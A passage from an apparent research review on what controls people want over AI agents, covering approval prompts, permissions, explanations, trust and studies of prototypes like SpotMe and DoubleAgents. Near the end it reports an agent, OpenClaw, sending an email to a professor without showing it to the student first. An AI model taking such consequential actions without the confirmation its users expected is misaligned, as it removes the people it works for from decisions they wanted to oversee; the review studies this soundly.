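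*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* recommends letting users review and edit a plan before the agent starts, and adding rollback and saved checkpoints. These recommendations are based on observations that users felt trapped after a poor first prompt, and that several thought it faster to start again than to ask for corrections. The observations are good evidence of a problem, but they don't show that people would use a plan editor.

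One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" for users who are not looking at the screen the whole time. Several said they would want the agent to notify them of errors. To do that, the agent must first detect the errors, and the freezes in Operator suggest that it can't be relied on to do so.

### What people want to know

Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey of 179 students on online degree programmes. The students rated the importance of 12 kinds of explanation and control, from 1 to 5, in systems that use AI to make recommendations or adapt to the user. An explanation of the criteria that led to a result had the highest median rating, 5. This is close to an answer to "Why did you act?". Ten items had a median of 4, including explanations of which data the system uses and the ability to return to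 the original state after changing settings. The lowest median, 3, was for the result matching the student's own self-assessment.

These ratings are weak evidence of students' priorities, because each student could call everything important without having to spend time reading the explanations. Opinions also varied widely, even though the medians were similar. Drzyzga suggests that people may have had different ideas of what an "explainable" system would look like.

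In the trial sessions reported in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, some people wanted only the finished result, while others wanted progress reports to help them supervise. Both groups found the long logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as routine ones. So people who disagree about how much an agent should report may still agree that it should make the important parts easy to find.

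One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study did not want to hear that the agent was clicking the only button on a page, but did want to hear about any decision it had to make. Others wanted a short account by default, with details they could open. If the agent departed from an agreed plan, they wanted it to point out the change, at the time or in a summary at the end.

People also differed over plans. One participant always wanted to see a plan, to check that the agent had understood. Another wanted one only before a long task, to glance at before doing something else. A third thought plans were useful only for complicated tasks that involve several websites, such as booking flights and hotels. With a proactive agent, there is another reason to show a plan, because the user has not written an instruction and may not know what task the agent has chosen.

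None of these sessions could show whether people want an agent to explain why it stayed silent, because the agent always had an instruction to follow and never had to decide whether to speak up.

### What the agent may see and use

Participants wanted to set limits on access both in advance and during a task. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study compared this to a phone app that must ask for access to contacts. Another never wanted the agent to open a health app. A third expected an agent working in the browser to ask again before turning on the microphone. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, one user did not want to give the agent a Google login.

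Yet people also wanted the agent to have information about them. Cheng and colleagues' participants suggested that it could fill in missing travel dates from a calendar, or learn from how the user had settled similar questions. The person who proposed the calendar also wanted the agent to tell the user what information it had and ask before using it. So people may mind a particular use of their data more than the agent having it.

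*Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) studied 23 pairs of people using an assistant that listens to conversations and asks permission to use a piece of information right after hearing it. The user can judge the actual remark instead of guessing months ahead what she might say. But the prompt limits only what the assistant does with a remark it has already heard. Someone who objects to being overheard needs a perception control that stops the listening.

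In homes and offices, an agent may observe people other than the one who sets its permissions. In a separate study of 15 people in Zargham's thesis, participants asked for features that a single permission screen for the account holder doesn't provide: individual profiles, user roles, access controls, and an assistant that adjusts what it says depending on who is in the room.

### Which wants recur

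Five wants appear in more than one study. The table compares the four groups of people who gave the most detailed answers.

| Want | Storyboards, 15 people | Simulated agent, 20 people | Operator and Manus, 31 people | Questionnaire, 179 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A say before important steps | Worry about losing control | Yes, above all before irreversible steps | Some wanted the agent to ask about preferences first | Not asked |
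| A way to stop or pause | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not asked |
| A way back | Not reported | Yes | Recommended by the researchers | Median 4, for settings |
| Reasons for decisions | Not reported | Yes, at real decision points | Mixed views on progress reports | Median 5 |
| Limits on access | Worry about intrusion | Yes | Some would not share logins | Median 4, for knowing which data the system uses |

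People disagree most clearly about how much they want to be involved. When making slides, some of the 31 people wanted to work on every slide, while others were content to let the agent write the outline and build the deck. One person preferred to do the groundwork alone and use AI to check that nothing was missing.

The same person can also want different things at different times. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted an agent to follow exact steps when automating a routine job on a website. Another, imagining a trip to an unfamiliar country, wanted suggestions. For many users, therefore, a setup question like "How proactive should your agent be?" has no single right answer. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* recommends asking users at the start of each session how much autonomy is acceptable, which would help with tasks the user begins. A proactive agent may have no such session,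 so it would have to rely on standing rules for different kinds of task.

### What stated wishes cannot show

Small samples usually reveal common wishes but can miss rarer ones. If one person in ten holds a certain wish, a random group of 15 has about a 21% chance of including nobody who holds it, and a random group of 31 has about a 4% chance. These groups were not random. The 20 technology workers probably knew more than most people about what can go wrong with software, and the students' answers can't be assumed to apply to people who have never studied online.

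Counts from open interviews are also hard to interpret because participants may want a control without thinking to mention it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* names two people as examples of those who wanted a pause or stop button, but the rest may have wanted one too. To estimate how many people want a control, researchers have to ask everyone the same question, and preferably make them give up something else to get it.

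Storyboards can cover emergencies and private moments that researchers could not easily stage. But participants have to imagine living with the assistant, and Zargham and his co-authors acknowledge in their study of personalisation that people might feel differently after using it. A storyboard can also leave out the agent's mistakes. Someone who welcomes an assistant that calls for help after a fall may be picturing a real fall, and might answer differently after three false alarms in a week.

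Trial sessions make mistakes visible, but they also make people unusually attentive. Cheng and colleagues' participants said that an agent's actions should always be visible on the screen, but they generally agreed that they would be unlikely to watch closely in real life, because an agent they watched closely would save them little time. Showing every action may therefore protect users less than they expect. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* notes that novelty may also partly explain its high ratings, since nobody in the study had used an agent before.

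What people want may also change with experience. The participant who expected people to let an agent buy pizza thought they would do so after it had succeeded a few times. If that is right, a survey taken before people use an agent will overstate how many prompts they want later. It also cannot show whether they will stop wanting prompts because the agent has proved reliable or because they are tired of answering. Khan and colleagues came somewhat closer to real use by having people choose among working settings in SpotMe.

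Simulated users do not solve this problem, although they are cheaper to ask. Xuan and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, play the participants in ten earlier studies of assistants, including the storyboard study. They scored how closely summaries of its answers matched the published findings, with 1 as a perfect match. Interview studies averaged 0.91, storyboard studies 0.87, and studies in which a hidden researcher played the assistant 0.82. At most hours of the day, the simulated users in the re-run of the smart-speaker field study answered a larger share of the speaker's prompts than real people had. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a language model tends to answer whatever it is asked. A company that surveyed simulated customers might therefore get plausible opinions but overestimate how often people will respond to help they didn't ask for.

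## How beliefs about an agent change the control people want

Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to approve every login, and others wanted no prompt until the last click. They may have had different tastes, but they may also have been picturing different agents, one that is careless with passwords and one that makes no mistakes before the payment page. If so, people would ask for different settings once they learned more about the agent, even if their tastes stayed the same.

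### What the agent achieves, how it works and what it is for

*Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people rely on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. It names three bases for trust. Performance is what the automation achieves, including its reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, which Lee and See compare to benevolence between people.

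The woman with the internet bill could doubt her agent on any of these grounds, and each doubt would give her a reason to want a different control.

| Basis | Her doubt | A control that helps | A control that helps less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | It often picks poor plans | An approval prompt before each switch | A limit on what it reads |
| Process | It compares prices and ignores contract length | A standing rule against contracts longer than a month | A setting for how often it speaks up |
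| Purpose | Its maker earns a commission on every switch | A scope control that rules out switching | An approval prompt, because the agent also chooses which plans she sees |

These pairings come from asking which control would prevent the harm the user fears. Lee and See, who had autopilots and factory controllers in mind, did not propose them.

People also infer one basis for trust from another. Someone who sees good results may infer that the method is sound, and from the method that the designers meant well. After six good suggestions, the woman may stop worrying about commissions, although she learned little about them from the suggestions. Lee and See report that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, and that trust based on an agent's motives lasts better than trust based only on its record.

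They also distinguish people who trust or distrust a whole system from people whose trust varies with its parts, a difference they call functional specificity. A control over which tasks the agent handles suits someone who trusts it to spot price increases but not to choose plans. Someone who judges the agent as a whole is more likely to switch it off after it chooses one bad plan, and lose the price alerts too.

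How much someone trusts machines in general poorly predicts how much they will check a machine's work. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. An agent that used a setup question such as "How much do you trust AI?" to decide how often to prompt each user could therefore prompt the wrong people most.

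### Briefing an AI and briefing a colleague

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions people write for an AI with those they write for a person. The 16 participants were engineers, researchers and designers from the study team's own institution, and all had long experience with AI tools that work for extended periods. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as designing a script-writing assistant or planning a home renovation, and imagined giving it to a new member of their team. They spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI. The study team told them that the AI was competent, could search the web and run code, and ran on the latest models, which then included GPT-5.

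Participants wrote an average of 346 words when briefing the AI and 175 when briefing a human colleague. The briefs for a colleague usually set a goal and let the colleague decide how to reach it. One participant simply suggested talking at the next meeting in two weeks. The briefs for the AI were more prescriptive. All 16 participants specified its outputs in detail, half listed the sources it should use, and about half set conditions for when it should stop and report.

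In the interviews, participants described an AI that would "blindly execute" what they wrote. One assumed it would "steamroll right ahead". Another expected it to respond to ambiguity by picking one direction and committing to it fully. A third worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler. These doubts are mostly about process. Participants thought the AI was powerful and could read far more than any colleague, but they did not expect it to notice when it should stop and think.

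Participants therefore wrote "tripwires", or conditions under which the AI had to pause. One participant, planning a literature review, told it to wait for her approval of the search criteria before it searched. Another demanded a daily report on what it had learned, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. He then had to add that it should otherwise "feel free to explore as broadly and widely as you see fit". The briefs for humans contained no such permission, because participants assumed colleagues would explore anyway.

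A user who restricts an agent tightly may have to loosen the restrictions by hand wherever she still wants it to take initiative. This is harder with a proactive agent. She can write ten prohibitions about her household accounts, but she can't list every kind of unrequested help she would welcome, since part of the agent's value is spotting things she hasn't thought of.

Some participants wanted check-ins to slow the AI down so that they could keep up with it. This reason is unrelated to mistakes, so they would still want check-ins from a more reliable agent, and would probably want them more if the agent were faster.

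Distrust only partly explains why participants wrote longer briefs for the AI than for colleagues. They also considered a colleague's attention more limited than the AI's, so they shortened the human briefs to avoid overwhelming anyone. A person who trusted both equally might still write more for the AI. The tripwires and the permissions to explore are better evidence that beliefs affect control, because participants tied them to specific expectations of how the AI would behave. But nobody carried out the briefs, so the study can't show whether the rules would have improved the work or whether participants would have kept them after seeing a first draft. Petridis and colleagues suspect that people without technical training who had the same doubts might give informal instructions or avoid delegating at all.

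How people think an agent is organised can also affect where they want to step in. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used tools in which several AI agents work together. Many pictured the agents as a team of specialists, such as a product manager and an engineer. Much of the risk in a team lies in the handovers, and participants had seen one agent's error carry over into another's work and agents get stuck in loops. They wanted to see what the agents passed to each other, and the study recommends letting users set checkpoints at critical decisions. A single approval prompt at the end would show the final result but not which agent had made a mistake.

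Naik and colleagues also conclude that technical users wanted detailed control, while non-technical users preferred guided workflows and simpler oversight. That would help designers choose defaults, but the evidence is thin. The study compared eight technical users with five non-technical users, and one of its main examples of a technical user who wanted predictable, human-directed workflows is listed among the participants as non-technical.

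### Teaching people how a system works

These interviews connect people's stated beliefs with what they say they want. To test whether a belief changes behaviour, researchers have to change the belief and watch what people do. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues did this in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants.

A randomly chosen half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use an assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, such as how a language model produces a batch of suggestions and the system filters them before showing any. The researchers call the resulting beliefs functional and structural mental models, respectively. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing the Tab key brought up to five suggestions for the next words,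 and a separate box took instructions on things like tone. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake into two suggestions in every set of five.

People who watched the longer video scored higher on a quiz about the mechanism. The researchers expected them to steer the assistant more and let fewer errors through.

| Measure | Result for people who learned how it worked |
|---|---|
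| Requesting, accepting and editing suggestions, and writing instructions | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference |
| Mistakes per word in the finished letter | More, by 0.67 standard deviations |
| Faulty suggestions accepted, per word | More |
| Relevance, flow and tone of the letter | No significant difference |
| Ease of use | Rated higher, but not by enough to pass the stricter test for several comparisons |

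Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem competent, so people trusted it too much. The explanation also taught them nothing that would help them spot a misspelled word. Hearing that the system filters its suggestions may even have led people to think the suggestions had already been checked.

The experiment is a good reason not to assume that explaining how an assistant works improves oversight, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation makes oversight worse. A pilot with eight people had the opposite result: 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group that learned only how to use the assistant were faulty, against 11% in the other group. In the main experiment, 67% of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. The researchers found no significant effect of native language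 on accepting faulty suggestions, but groups of 24 are small for such a test. They are also too small to rule out modest differences in how people used the controls.

In interviews afterwards, both groups said they had felt in control because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted, reject them and edit the text. One participant liked having to ask. A proactive assistant would remove that source of control by offering suggestions unasked, so the high ratings in this study are weak evidence of how people would feel about one.

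### How much control is enough

People often abandon a forecasting model after learning that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model they could adjust. Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a model, which they were told was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

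In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model |
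|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, even though a change of 2 percentiles can correct only about a ninth of the model's average error. People with the 2-percentile limit changed the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared much less about how much they had. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts raised the share of people choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. So the wish to adjust advice does not depend on a belief about machines.

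In these experiments, a little control helped people because the model was usually better than they were. With a personal agent, the same effect could do harm. If the agent lets the woman choose the start date of her new contract, she may be more willing to accept a contract she should refuse. She is about to move, so what matters is the length of the contract, which she can't change by choosing the start date.

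In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings that did nothing. In an interview study and an online study with an experimental social media feed, people were more satisfied when settings were present, whether or not they worked. When the feed did not behave as they expected, they often blamed themselves. This would be dangerous with an agent that spends money, because people who blame themselves for a broken setting are unlikely to report it.

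Later work has weakened the case for such placebo effects. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025) found a much smaller effect than the original one. An older, related claim is that people feel more likely to win merely because they made a choice, such as picking their own lottery ticket. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) tested this claim in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choice rarely had this effect unless it really improved people's chances.

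Neither result contradicts Dietvorst and colleagues, who measured whether people would use a model and gave them a small amount of real control. But together the two results suggest that a slider that has no effect will not reliably reassure people. Perceived control can still differ from actual control because users rarely get to test a setting. If the woman tells her agent never to contact a provider without asking her, she won't learn whether the rule works until the agent would otherwise have contacted one. Mistaken beliefs of this kind about permissions have contributed to real failures.

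### When people look for an explanation

An explanation could correct such a belief, but only if the user reads it. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that people decide whether to read an explanation by judging whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. They borrow these criteria from a framework by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein.

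On this account, a user who expects to be able to intervene has a reason to read the agent's explanation. If the woman thinks she can still stop the switch, she has a reason to find out why the agent chose that plan. A user who thinks the agent is reliable has less reason to read the explanation, because she expects it to confirm what she would have done anyway.

People who overestimate their own influence may keep asking a forecasting agent why it predicts a bad outcome, even though the outcome depends on events they can't affect. If they overestimate the agent instead, they may skip the reasons for an action they could have stopped. Beretta and Rinzivillo add that people may avoid explanations that would worry them, such as a financial assistant's list of limitations, or dismiss explanations because they think they already know how the system works.

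This is an argument, and the paper reports no experiment to support it. It does cite research on parts of the problem, including a study in which time pressure made people follow AI suggestions more often, however good the explanation was. It also relies on the illusion of control, citing work from 1975. Klusowski and colleagues later tested that line of research and found it poorly supported. The main prediction does not depend on an illusion, however, because people who correctly believe they can intervene have just as much reason to read. Researchers could test the prediction by giving two groups the same log of an agent's actions, making the actions reversible for only one group, and counting how many people in each group open the log.

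If the argument is right, people will rarely read explanations of why an agent stayed silent. They have no pending action to stop, and a user who trusts the agent has no reason to suspect that it missed anything. The woman would probably look up why the agent hadn't mentioned her bill only after she noticed the extra $18 herself.

### Controls also change beliefs

A user who trusts an agent may choose looser settings, but the settings also determine what she sees of the agent, and so what she comes to believe about it. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this second effect in an experiment with 818 people, and found that having some control over a forecasting model made people more willing to give up that control later. Some participants had to use the model as it was for ten forecasts, while others could adjust it. All of them then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust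 the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. They also had more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves.

The people who had to use the unaltered model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how badly they might have done. This may also explain part of the difference.

Petridis and colleagues suggest that users will relax their rules for agents after good drafts and successful check-ins, as managers do with new employees, but they have not tested this. Users of DoubleAgents, a configurable prototype, came to rely on it more as they used it.

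Users may rely on an agent more without judging its accuracy better, because each control setting gives them different evidence. For example, an agent might be right 80 times out of 100. If it asks before each action and the user checks carefully, she will learn that it is right 80% of the time. If it acts without asking and she notices only half of the 20 mistakes, she will think it is right 90% of the time. If she has set it to stay silent, she will learn nothing and keep her original opinion. A user who lets the agent act therefore sees a record that seems to justify that choice, while a user who silenced it never finds out whether that was a mistake.

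A survey that finds looser settings among trusting users therefore can't show whether the trust or the settings came first. Something else, such as past experience, may also have caused both. Lee and See describe research in which pilots used to automation trusted it and relied on it more than students did, and Petridis and colleagues did not control for their participants' past successes and failures with AI. To separate these influences, researchers would have to assign settings at random, track what people believe about an agent as they use it for some weeks, and then let them choose their settings again. The experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues comes closest to this, but it lasted one session and used a model that made forecasts without acting on them.

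## What people choose when they can configure a proactive agent

In the forecasting experiments, people could adjust a number, but the model didn't monitor them or start interactions. To learn how people would configure an agent that does both, researchers have to build one with working settings. SpotMe, a browser extension from Khan and colleagues, is the fullest attempt so far, and the project began without any software.

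### How SpotMe decides whether to speak

For the formative study, a researcher secretly played the assistant for 14 people from fields such as journalism, police crime analysis and human rights. Each explored a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States for 45 to 60 minutes, thinking aloud. The researcher watched on a shared screen and sent a chat message whenever help seemed useful. The researcher made 70 unrequested interventions, and participants took up 38.

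Khan and colleagues sorted those 38 into eight kinds of support, such as finding a view, correcting a misread number and suggesting where to look next. They used the other 32 to help shape the three modes (silence, ask and assist) and the controls over them. They didn't draw on these for the list, because people often turned down a familiar kind of help that came at a bad moment. One participant, for example, muttered "whatever that means" at a label but declined an offer to explain it. The list therefore covers help that people accepted from one human helper, and SpotMe's later users could choose only among those eight kinds.

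SpotMe replaces the hidden researcher with GPT-5.4, a language model. Every 15 seconds, the extension sends the model ten screenshots, a log of mouse and keyboard use, and a transcript of what the person said, all covering the last 30 seconds. A decision takes about 13 seconds on average. If one takes longer than 15, SpotMe skips a turn so that late advice doesn't pile up.

The model first describes what the person seems to be doing and looks for one specific way to help. If it finds none, SpotMe stays silent. Otherwise, the model assesses how strong its evidence is, what the help would add, what would stay unresolved without it, and what harm it would do if the model has misread the situation. This is Horvitz's utility rule expressed in words instead of numbers. SpotMe asks first when a short question would settle something uncertain, and assists directly when the evidence is good enough.

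If a user says that 70% of the incidents involved Black people while the chart in front of him shows 35%, SpotMe gives him the right number immediately. It does so because there is strong evidence that he misread the chart, a correction can do little harm, and without one he may go on to use the wrong figure.

SpotMe applies the user's settings last, and they can only reduce what it does. If the model selects "assist" but the user has set the ceiling at "ask", SpotMe asks. If the user has switched off that kind of support, it stays silent. The Audit panel records both the level the model selected and the level the settings allowed. The one exception is that SpotMe may try to repair an earlier message of its own that confused or annoyed the user, whenever the ceiling lets it speak.

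### Watching closely without speaking up

The main study had 16 participants, including a police officer, a journalist and a finance lead. They all started with every perception channel and every kind of support switched on, and with the ceiling set to assist. They used SpotMe for 5 to 10 minutes, then the Audit panel for 15 to 20 minutes, and then the controls for 20 to 25 minutes. They first changed one perception setting and one initiative setting to try them out, then chose the configuration they thought they would want on their own computers.

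| Final ceiling | Kept all three channels on | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ask | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Silence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Depends on the situation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Four of the nine people who let SpotMe see and hear everything did not want it to help without asking. One chose "silence" so that SpotMe could keep following her work and answer directly when she asked, without needing any background. Another chose "ask" for working alone. With teammates, she would switch to "silence" but "wouldn't change anything else", and would read the Audit panel afterwards to see how SpotMe had interpreted the discussion.

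A single slider could not give these four people what they chose, just as it could not for the woman and her neighbour, who wanted different kinds of help. Khan and colleagues conclude that perception and participation (how far the agent may enter the user's work) are separate boundaries, and that designers shouldn't infer one from the other.

The two preferences may still be related. Five of the nine people who kept every channel on chose assist, compared with two of the other seven. If the preferences were unrelated, a gap at least this large in that direction would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time in a group of 16. So the study can't show whether people who allow more perception also tend to allow more initiative. Either way, the case for separate settings only requires that some people want a combination that a single slider lacks.

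People who set their ceiling at assist did not want constant help. One of them found it "tedious and annoying" to answer a question each time and preferred to ignore help he didn't need. Another said he would drop to ask if SpotMe kept "pinging me over and over again". In Horvitz's rule, a prompt protects the user from an unwanted action, but people who chose ask mostly wanted to finish a thought before seeing the answer. One of them said, "You need your human mind to work." A prompt still interrupts, but it lets the user decline a hint, which they can't unread once they've seen it.

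Most people left all eight kinds of support on. The exceptions involved help that could steer their conclusions. One participant turned off interpretation because he thought it "kind of risky" for an AI to tell him what to think about the patterns. Another kept suggestions of where to look next but called them a "double-edged sword", since they could draw her towards one state and away from others. The woman with the internet bill might similarly want to hear that the price has gone up but not which provider the agent recommends.

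*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a design framework, also separates which work an agent takes on from how far it proceeds with that work. It distinguishes help with the user's current task from help with a separate one. The internet bill is a separate task for a woman who is busy writing to her sister. All eight of SpotMe's kinds of support are for the current task. Its participants never had to decide whether they wanted help with a separate task, so their willingness to leave nearly everything on may not extend to that kind of help.

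Participants' willingness to leave perception channels on calls for similar caution. The screen showed only a public dashboard, so leaving the screen channel on revealed almost nothing private, and the researchers cleared the data before the next participant arrived. All the channels also started on, and people often keep default settings. The defaults can't explain everything, however, because only five of the 16 participants finished with every channel on and the ceiling set to assist.

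Some participants expected that an on/off switch would not be enough at home. One imagined her husband coming in to discuss something personal while the dashboard was open. She wanted SpotMe to ignore that conversation but keep listening for remarks about the data. SpotMe would have to process both to tell them apart, so it would still hear the personal conversation even if it didn't use it.

### What people learned from recorded silences

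Before they saw the Audit panel, some participants misread SpotMe's silence. One remembered thinking, "why is it taking so long?" Another thought it was lagging or waiting for a direct question. After reading the panel's entries, they described an agent that kept deciding whether to step in. All 16 participants gave at least 5 out of 7 to the statement that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked, and the average was 6.44.

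A user who can't tell a quiet agent from a broken one has little reason to choose silence. One participant said that being able to review SpotMe's decisions later "really helped" her move from assist to ask. But everyone read the Audit panel before trying the controls, and no comparison group configured SpotMe without it. So the study can't show that the record changed anyone's settings, or that the scores would have been lower with a simpler display, such as a light showing that the agent is running.

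People could understand a decision and still think it was wrong. SpotMe stayed silent with one participant because she had already found what she was looking for. She understood the reasoning but would have liked confirmation that she was in the right place. Another participant at first wanted the same confirmation, then read the entry and decided it was good not to be "spoon fed". A third thought SpotMe was right to correct her misuse of the word "rate" but disagreed with part of its explanation. In all, five participants disputed a decision or part of the reasoning behind it.

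Five participants also wanted to know how SpotMe drew its conclusions from what it sensed. An entry might list cursor movements and then report that the user seemed confused. "How would it know I'm confused?" one of them asked, wondering whether SpotMe was going by the time she spent on each click. A longer explanation might not answer this, because the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its decision.

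Reading the Audit panel does not change what SpotMe does next. One participant wanted to mark each decision as good or bad and tell SpotMe, "Don't stay silent next time." But another noticed that his negative comment seemed to have influenced a later decision to stay silent, and he didn't want one reaction to count as an instruction. Khan and colleagues recommend letting people judge a single decision without changing future behaviour, and asking them explicitly whether the judgement should apply more widely.

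### Acting so that the agent can follow

Some people changed how they worked once they knew what SpotMe monitored. One highlighted text "on purpose" because he knew SpotMe tracked his clicks. Another began asking leading questions. Three more expected to need more effort if an input channel was off. One of them said that without the microphone she would have to click and scroll more deliberately, which she found "a little bit" tiring to think about.

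Khan and colleagues call this legibility work, and they consider it a possible drawback of showing people what an agent perceives. People explore data partly by clicking and talking, so someone who does these things to inform the agent may explore differently. The woman with the internet bill might start opening bills she would rather ignore so that the agent notices them.

Legibility work can also be useful to the user. Highlighting a sentence is a quick way to direct the agent's attention without opening a settings page or typing a request. The work is probably more of a burden when people do it to prevent mistakes than when they do it to get something extra. The evidence is thin, since it comes from five of 16 people in a study that required everyone to think aloud, so they were already talking for an audience.

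### Writing rules while watching the agent work

SpotMe's settings are switches, but users can also configure an agent by writing rules for it. The long briefs that Petridis and colleagues collected show how hard it is to think of everything in advance. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *DoubleAgents* by letting people revise the rules as they watch the agent apply them.

DoubleAgents organises a university seminar series by email. The user sets the goal, but each day the agent decides whether to write to a speaker, wait or ask the user what to do. It follows rules written in plain English, such as to stop contacting anyone who has ignored three emails. The agent sums up progress, selects the rules that apply, proposes a plan and drafts the messages, and the user can edit or reject its work at each stage.

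The screen highlights the rule behind each plan, so users can see why the system acted and edit that rule. SpotMe's Audit panel doesn't offer an explanation that users can edit. An organiser who thinks a reminder came too soon can change the rule that prompted it. However, the system doesn't always select the right rules. On 30 test scenarios, it scored 0.70, where 1 means that it picked every applicable rule and no others.

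When no rule covers a situation, the agent should stop and ask. If a speaker wants to give her talk over Zoom and the rules don't mention remote talks, the organiser decides, and the system turns the answer into a new rule. The next speaker who asks about Zoom then gets an answer without the system asking the organiser again. This is risky because the organiser may have meant to make an exception for only one person.

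The organiser can rehearse with speakers played by language models before any real email goes out. These might include a famous professor who rarely replies and a friend who answers at once. A simulated day takes a minute or two, so problems that would take weeks to appear come up in one sitting. One participant said that the simulated speakers asked for funding or needed to reschedule, which forced the participant to decide how to handle such requests and write rules for them.

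### Does growing reliance mean better judgement?

Long and colleagues tested the system with ten daily users of generative AI, aged 21 to 30. They scheduled an hour of simulated seminars on each of two consecutive days. The scores below are out of 7, and the first three rows are approximate averages.

| Measure | Earlier score | After the second day |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with the agent planning | 5 | 6.5 |
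| Comfort with it drafting emails | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Comfort with it drafting and sending emails | 3 | 4.3 |
| Reported reliance on the system | 4.90 | 5.75 |

The earlier comfort scores were collected before people used the system, and the earlier reliance score at the end of the first day. People became more comfortable with everything except the agent emailing speakers by itself to ask for clarification, where comfort did not change significantly. One participant said they might want to check such emails because these usually fall outside the plan and the rules.

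These scores don't measure whether trust became better calibrated. That would require data on how often the agent was wrong and whether users caught it. Reliance can grow because users have learned where the agent is dependable, or because they haven't yet noticed it make a mistake, and either could explain the rise from 4.90 to 5.75. Users were warier of letting the agent send emails than draft them. This is sensible, but it may only reflect the greater harm of sending a bad email, not any knowledge of how often the agent writes one.

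Participants' comments about checking were mixed. One now skimmed the other features because the agent "flags when it doesn't know". Another planned to read the summary of communications instead of each reply. A third had skimmed a speaker's reply, thought everything was settled, and would have missed the problem without a flag.

Users then depend on the detector to flag the right messages. In a separate test, it judged correctly in 93 of 100 scenarios whether a message needed the user's attention, but that figure doesn't separate missed problems from false alarms. Suppose that ten of 100 replies raise something new and the detector misses three of them. An organiser who reads every reply could still catch all three, while one who responds only to flags would catch none and wouldn't know that the detector had missed anything.

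The real deployments can't settle the question either. Two doctoral students used DoubleAgents to invite speakers to three events, with ten, six and 11 invitees, over four to 12 days. Both had rehearsed for at least two hours, and both kept the right to approve every action. One had to rehearse again during the deployment because "real life is super complex". They found that the system saved time and suited their work, but they never let it send emails unsupervised. Their willingness to use the agent is evidence that they accept one that must ask before acting, but it doesn't show that they would have given it more autonomy.

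### Why an email needs its own rule

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examines what happens when users have no such ceiling. The researchers gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. None had used it before. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5, including one for how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

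| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without first showing it to the student. All 20 students named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for regretting that the agent acted without approval, even while accepting that it did the work well.

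OpenClaw arguably had permission to send the email, since the task was to have one written and sent, and one student acknowledged telling it to send the email. That student still wanted to see the final version in case something needed to be added or removed. The student had authorised an email to the professor without approving its wording. There can be good reason for an agent to show users the text of a message even when they clearly want it sent.

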